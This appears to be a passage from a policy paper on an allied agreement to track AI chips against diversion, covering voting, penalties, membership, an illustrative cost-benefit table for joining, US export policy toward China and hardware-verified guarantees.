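A consensus rule protects small members from obligations they didn't accept, but it also lets one government block updates to a control list, as has happened under the Wassenaar Arrangement. Majority voting keeps the rules current, but some parliaments will have to apply requirements their governments voted against. If the EU voted as one, the agreement would have eight parties, and it could require six votes to change a threshold or mechanism. No single party could then block a change, and the United States would need the support of five other parties to pass one.

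The United States might refuse to be outvoted on a matter of security, although losing a vote would do it fairly little harm. The agreement would set only a minimum, and the United States could still apply stricter rules under the EAR. A smaller member that lost a vote could have the right to opt out, but the chips concerned would then lose recognition.

Penalties are easiest to agree on if each government punishes its own companies. A government might set the fine too low or never collect it, so the agreement should set a minimum, such as the full sale value of the diverted chips. It also needs a penalty for governments that ignore violations. The other members could stop recognising such a government's certificates, and its designers would then have to deal with BIS directly. This suspension should take effect automatically after six months' warning, which would leave time to fix an honest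 delay or mistake and avoid a vote in which members might protect an important ally.

The rules for new members should be public. CEPA, an American think tank on European affairs, complains that Pax Silica's criteria for participants are unclear and its commitments vague. With published criteria, Malaysia or Saudi Arabia would know exactly what to do to get easier access to chips. Admitting members only by invitation, however, would let the parties keep out a government that passed the right law as a cover for smuggling. To guard against that risk while using published criteria, the parties could admit a newcomer for a trial year before recognising its certificates.

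Taiwan needs a special arrangement because most governments don't recognise it as a state. It could join the agreement as a "separate customs territory", as it did when it joined the World Trade Organization. China would protest, but an agreement without Taiwan would lack TSMC's production counts, which are the best check on what designers report.

### A worked decision to join

Suppose a country has one designer, which sells 20,000 accelerators a year at $10,000 each and earns a margin of $4,000 on each. All figures in this example are illustrative.

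Joining would cost the designer $6 million a year for engineering, audits and timing servers. The designer would also lose 1,000 chip sales, or 5% of its total, to buyers who dislike tracking, and with them $4 million in margin. In return, BIS would accept the country's own licences, and the faster approvals would let the designer sell 2,000 more chips in the Gulf and Southeast Asia, worth $8 million. Members would also recognise its certificates in their public tenders, which would win it another 500 sales, worth $2 million.

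The government also wants to keep its access to the American chips its economy depends on. If membership cut the yearly risk of a supply interruption by one percentage point, and an interruption would cost $500 million, that reduction in risk would be worth $5 million a year.

| Illustrative value, $ million a year | Full terms | BIS doesn't accept national licences | BIS holds all location data |
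|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | −6 | −6 | −6 |
| Buyers lost over tracking | −4 | −4 | −12 |
| Faster licences | +8 | 0 | +8 |
| Market access | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| Assured supply | +5 | +5 | +5 |
| Net result | +5 | −3 | −3 |

Under the full terms, the government gains $5 million a year and joins. If BIS keeps every licensing decision, the government loses the $8 million and refuses. The last column shows the case where an American database drives away 15% of buyers instead of 5%, and the government again refuses. Washington could therefore lose the agreement by insisting on either full control of licensing or an American database.

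The decision changes again when other countries join. Suppose each of the others has a designer of the same size, and each designer whose country joins loses 1,000 buyers over tracking, all of whom switch to a country that stayed out. If only one other country has joined, staying out brings in $4 million a year, which is less than the $5 million from joining. If two have joined, it brings in $8 million. The last of seven countries would earn $24 million by refusing. So the agreement becomes less attractive to the remaining governments as more countries join, and the first few members would have good reason to worry that the others will refuse.

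The holdout might gain even more from Nvidia's customers. One-thousandth of the H100 equivalents that Nvidia shipped in the last quarter of 2025 is nearly 3,000, and matching their computing power would take more than 11,000 RNGD chips. That is more than FuriosaAI plans to make in an average quarter of 2027, so a holdout's designer would have more buyers than it could supply.

American law can remove this advantage. If BIS applied the security requirement directly to the holdout's designer, as it would under the deadline for allies, buyers could no longer avoid tracking by switching to that designer. The designer would bear the $10 million in compliance costs and lost sales without getting faster licences or recognition, so its government would do better to join. The threat works on any designer that uses TSMC or Samsung, but it wouldn't stop buyers from going to Huawei.

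### Data, small companies and American reliability

A promise to keep location data at home may protect it less than a government expects. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can demand data from American companies even when it is stored abroad. If a Korean agency rented its timing servers from Amazon, or used a service that Nvidia ran, American authorities could still demand the records. To avoid this, the national body would need to run the servers itself or hire a local company. The agreement should also bar members from using the records for anything except finding diverted chips, since tax officials and trade negotiators would also find them useful.

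Small companies can complain that the same rules burden them more than large ones. In the example, suppose that $4 million of the $6 million compliance cost is fixed and the rest is $100 per chip. The designer that sells 20,000 chips then pays $300 per chip, while one that sells 2,000 pays $2,100, or 21% of the price. For Nvidia, the fixed part would be a few dollars per chip at most. Letting small sellers use inventories would help. Governments could also pay for an open-source security block and shared timing servers, which would remove much of the fixed cost. American companies might call that a subsidy, but they could use the same block.

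The doubt about American reliability is harder to settle. The $5 million for assured supply in the example depends on a promise, and a government would gain nothing from joining if it didn't believe that promise. American policy on sales to China has changed often enough to justify some doubt. Until January 2026, BIS presumed that it would refuse licences to send the most powerful accelerators there. It then began to consider sales of chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, and the president had said the United States would take 25% of the revenue. Pablo Chavez of the Center for a New American Security, whom CEPA quotes, described the result as discipline for the coalition with exceptions for Washington.

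According to the law firm Morgan Lewis, the easier licensing policy for sending accelerators to China covers only chips exported directly from the United States. Applications to send them from a third country still face a presumption of denial. FuriosaAI's RNGD chip has about a quarter of the computing power of Nvidia's H200, but the company couldn't use the easier policy to ship it to China from Taiwan. It would have to send the chips through the United States first, and a cap based on American sales would still limit how many it could ship.

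American officials can reasonably reply that asking allies to protect the newest technology fits a strategy, described by the Elcano Royal Institute, of selling China older chips while keeping it a generation behind. The H200 sales also require licences, tests and customer checks, and a government can sell a chip to an approved buyer and still want to know if it ends up with someone else. But these arguments justify the sales better than they justify treating allied companies differently.

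Congress may change the policy again. Mast's text would cancel existing licences for sales to China, suspend new ones until Commerce submitted a strategy, and then permanently ban sales of the more powerful chips. Its definition of those chips would disadvantage newcomers. A chip first marketed after 1 January 2026 would be permanently banned at a TPP of 4,800, while an older one could have a TPP of almost 21,000 if it was not too dense. A new Korean or British chip with the same performance as the H200 would therefore be banned, even though the H200 would remain eligible for a licence.

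An equal-treatment clause would address most of this complaint. Whenever the United States relaxed or tightened its rules for sales to China, the change would apply the same day to members' designers, wherever their chips shipped from. Members could also ask for 180 days' notice before BIS withdrew a licensing benefit, except in an emergency. Neither promise would bind Congress unless Congress put it into law. An allied government could protect itself by making its own obligations lapse if the benefits ended, which would give American companies a reason to defend the benefits.

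### Wider agreements that hardware would verify

Some researchers have proposed agreements that would go well beyond finding smuggled chips. In work for the British research agency ARIA, Aarne and Petrie describe flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-resistant enclosure with a second processor that could prove how the chip had been used and enforce rules on its future use. States could then check whether a rival was keeping a promise about, for example, how it trained and tested powerful models.

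Rival states would have to trust the same hardware. Aarne and Petrie point to long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, and expect some states to insist on developing a new design together. If cooperation proved impossible, each of two blocs could supply its own security processor for every chip, and the chip would lock unless both processors gave the same output. A country outside both blocs could trust the device as long as it didn't think the blocs were colluding. Aarne and Petrie suggest that using two processors might raise the cost of the protection from 5% to 10% of the cost of the chip.

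That idea could also help with a smaller agreement. A European or Indian buyer who feared a hidden American shutdown function might accept a chip if engineers from several member countries had reviewed its security firmware line by line. Full duplication would be excessive for a location check.

FlexHEGs would require far more participation than a location agreement. An international body would register chip factories, AI chips and data centres, and its staff would watch production on site. States would also have to account for powerful chips without FlexHEGs, because a country could otherwise stockpile them and train a forbidden model in secret. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that most policy goals would need some assurance that all relevant actors worldwide were following the rules. In practice, this would require China's cooperation. The United States and its allies can start tracking their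 own chips without China's consent, but they couldn't verify limits on AI development worldwide unless China let inspectors into its factories and accepted the same inspections of US and allied factories.
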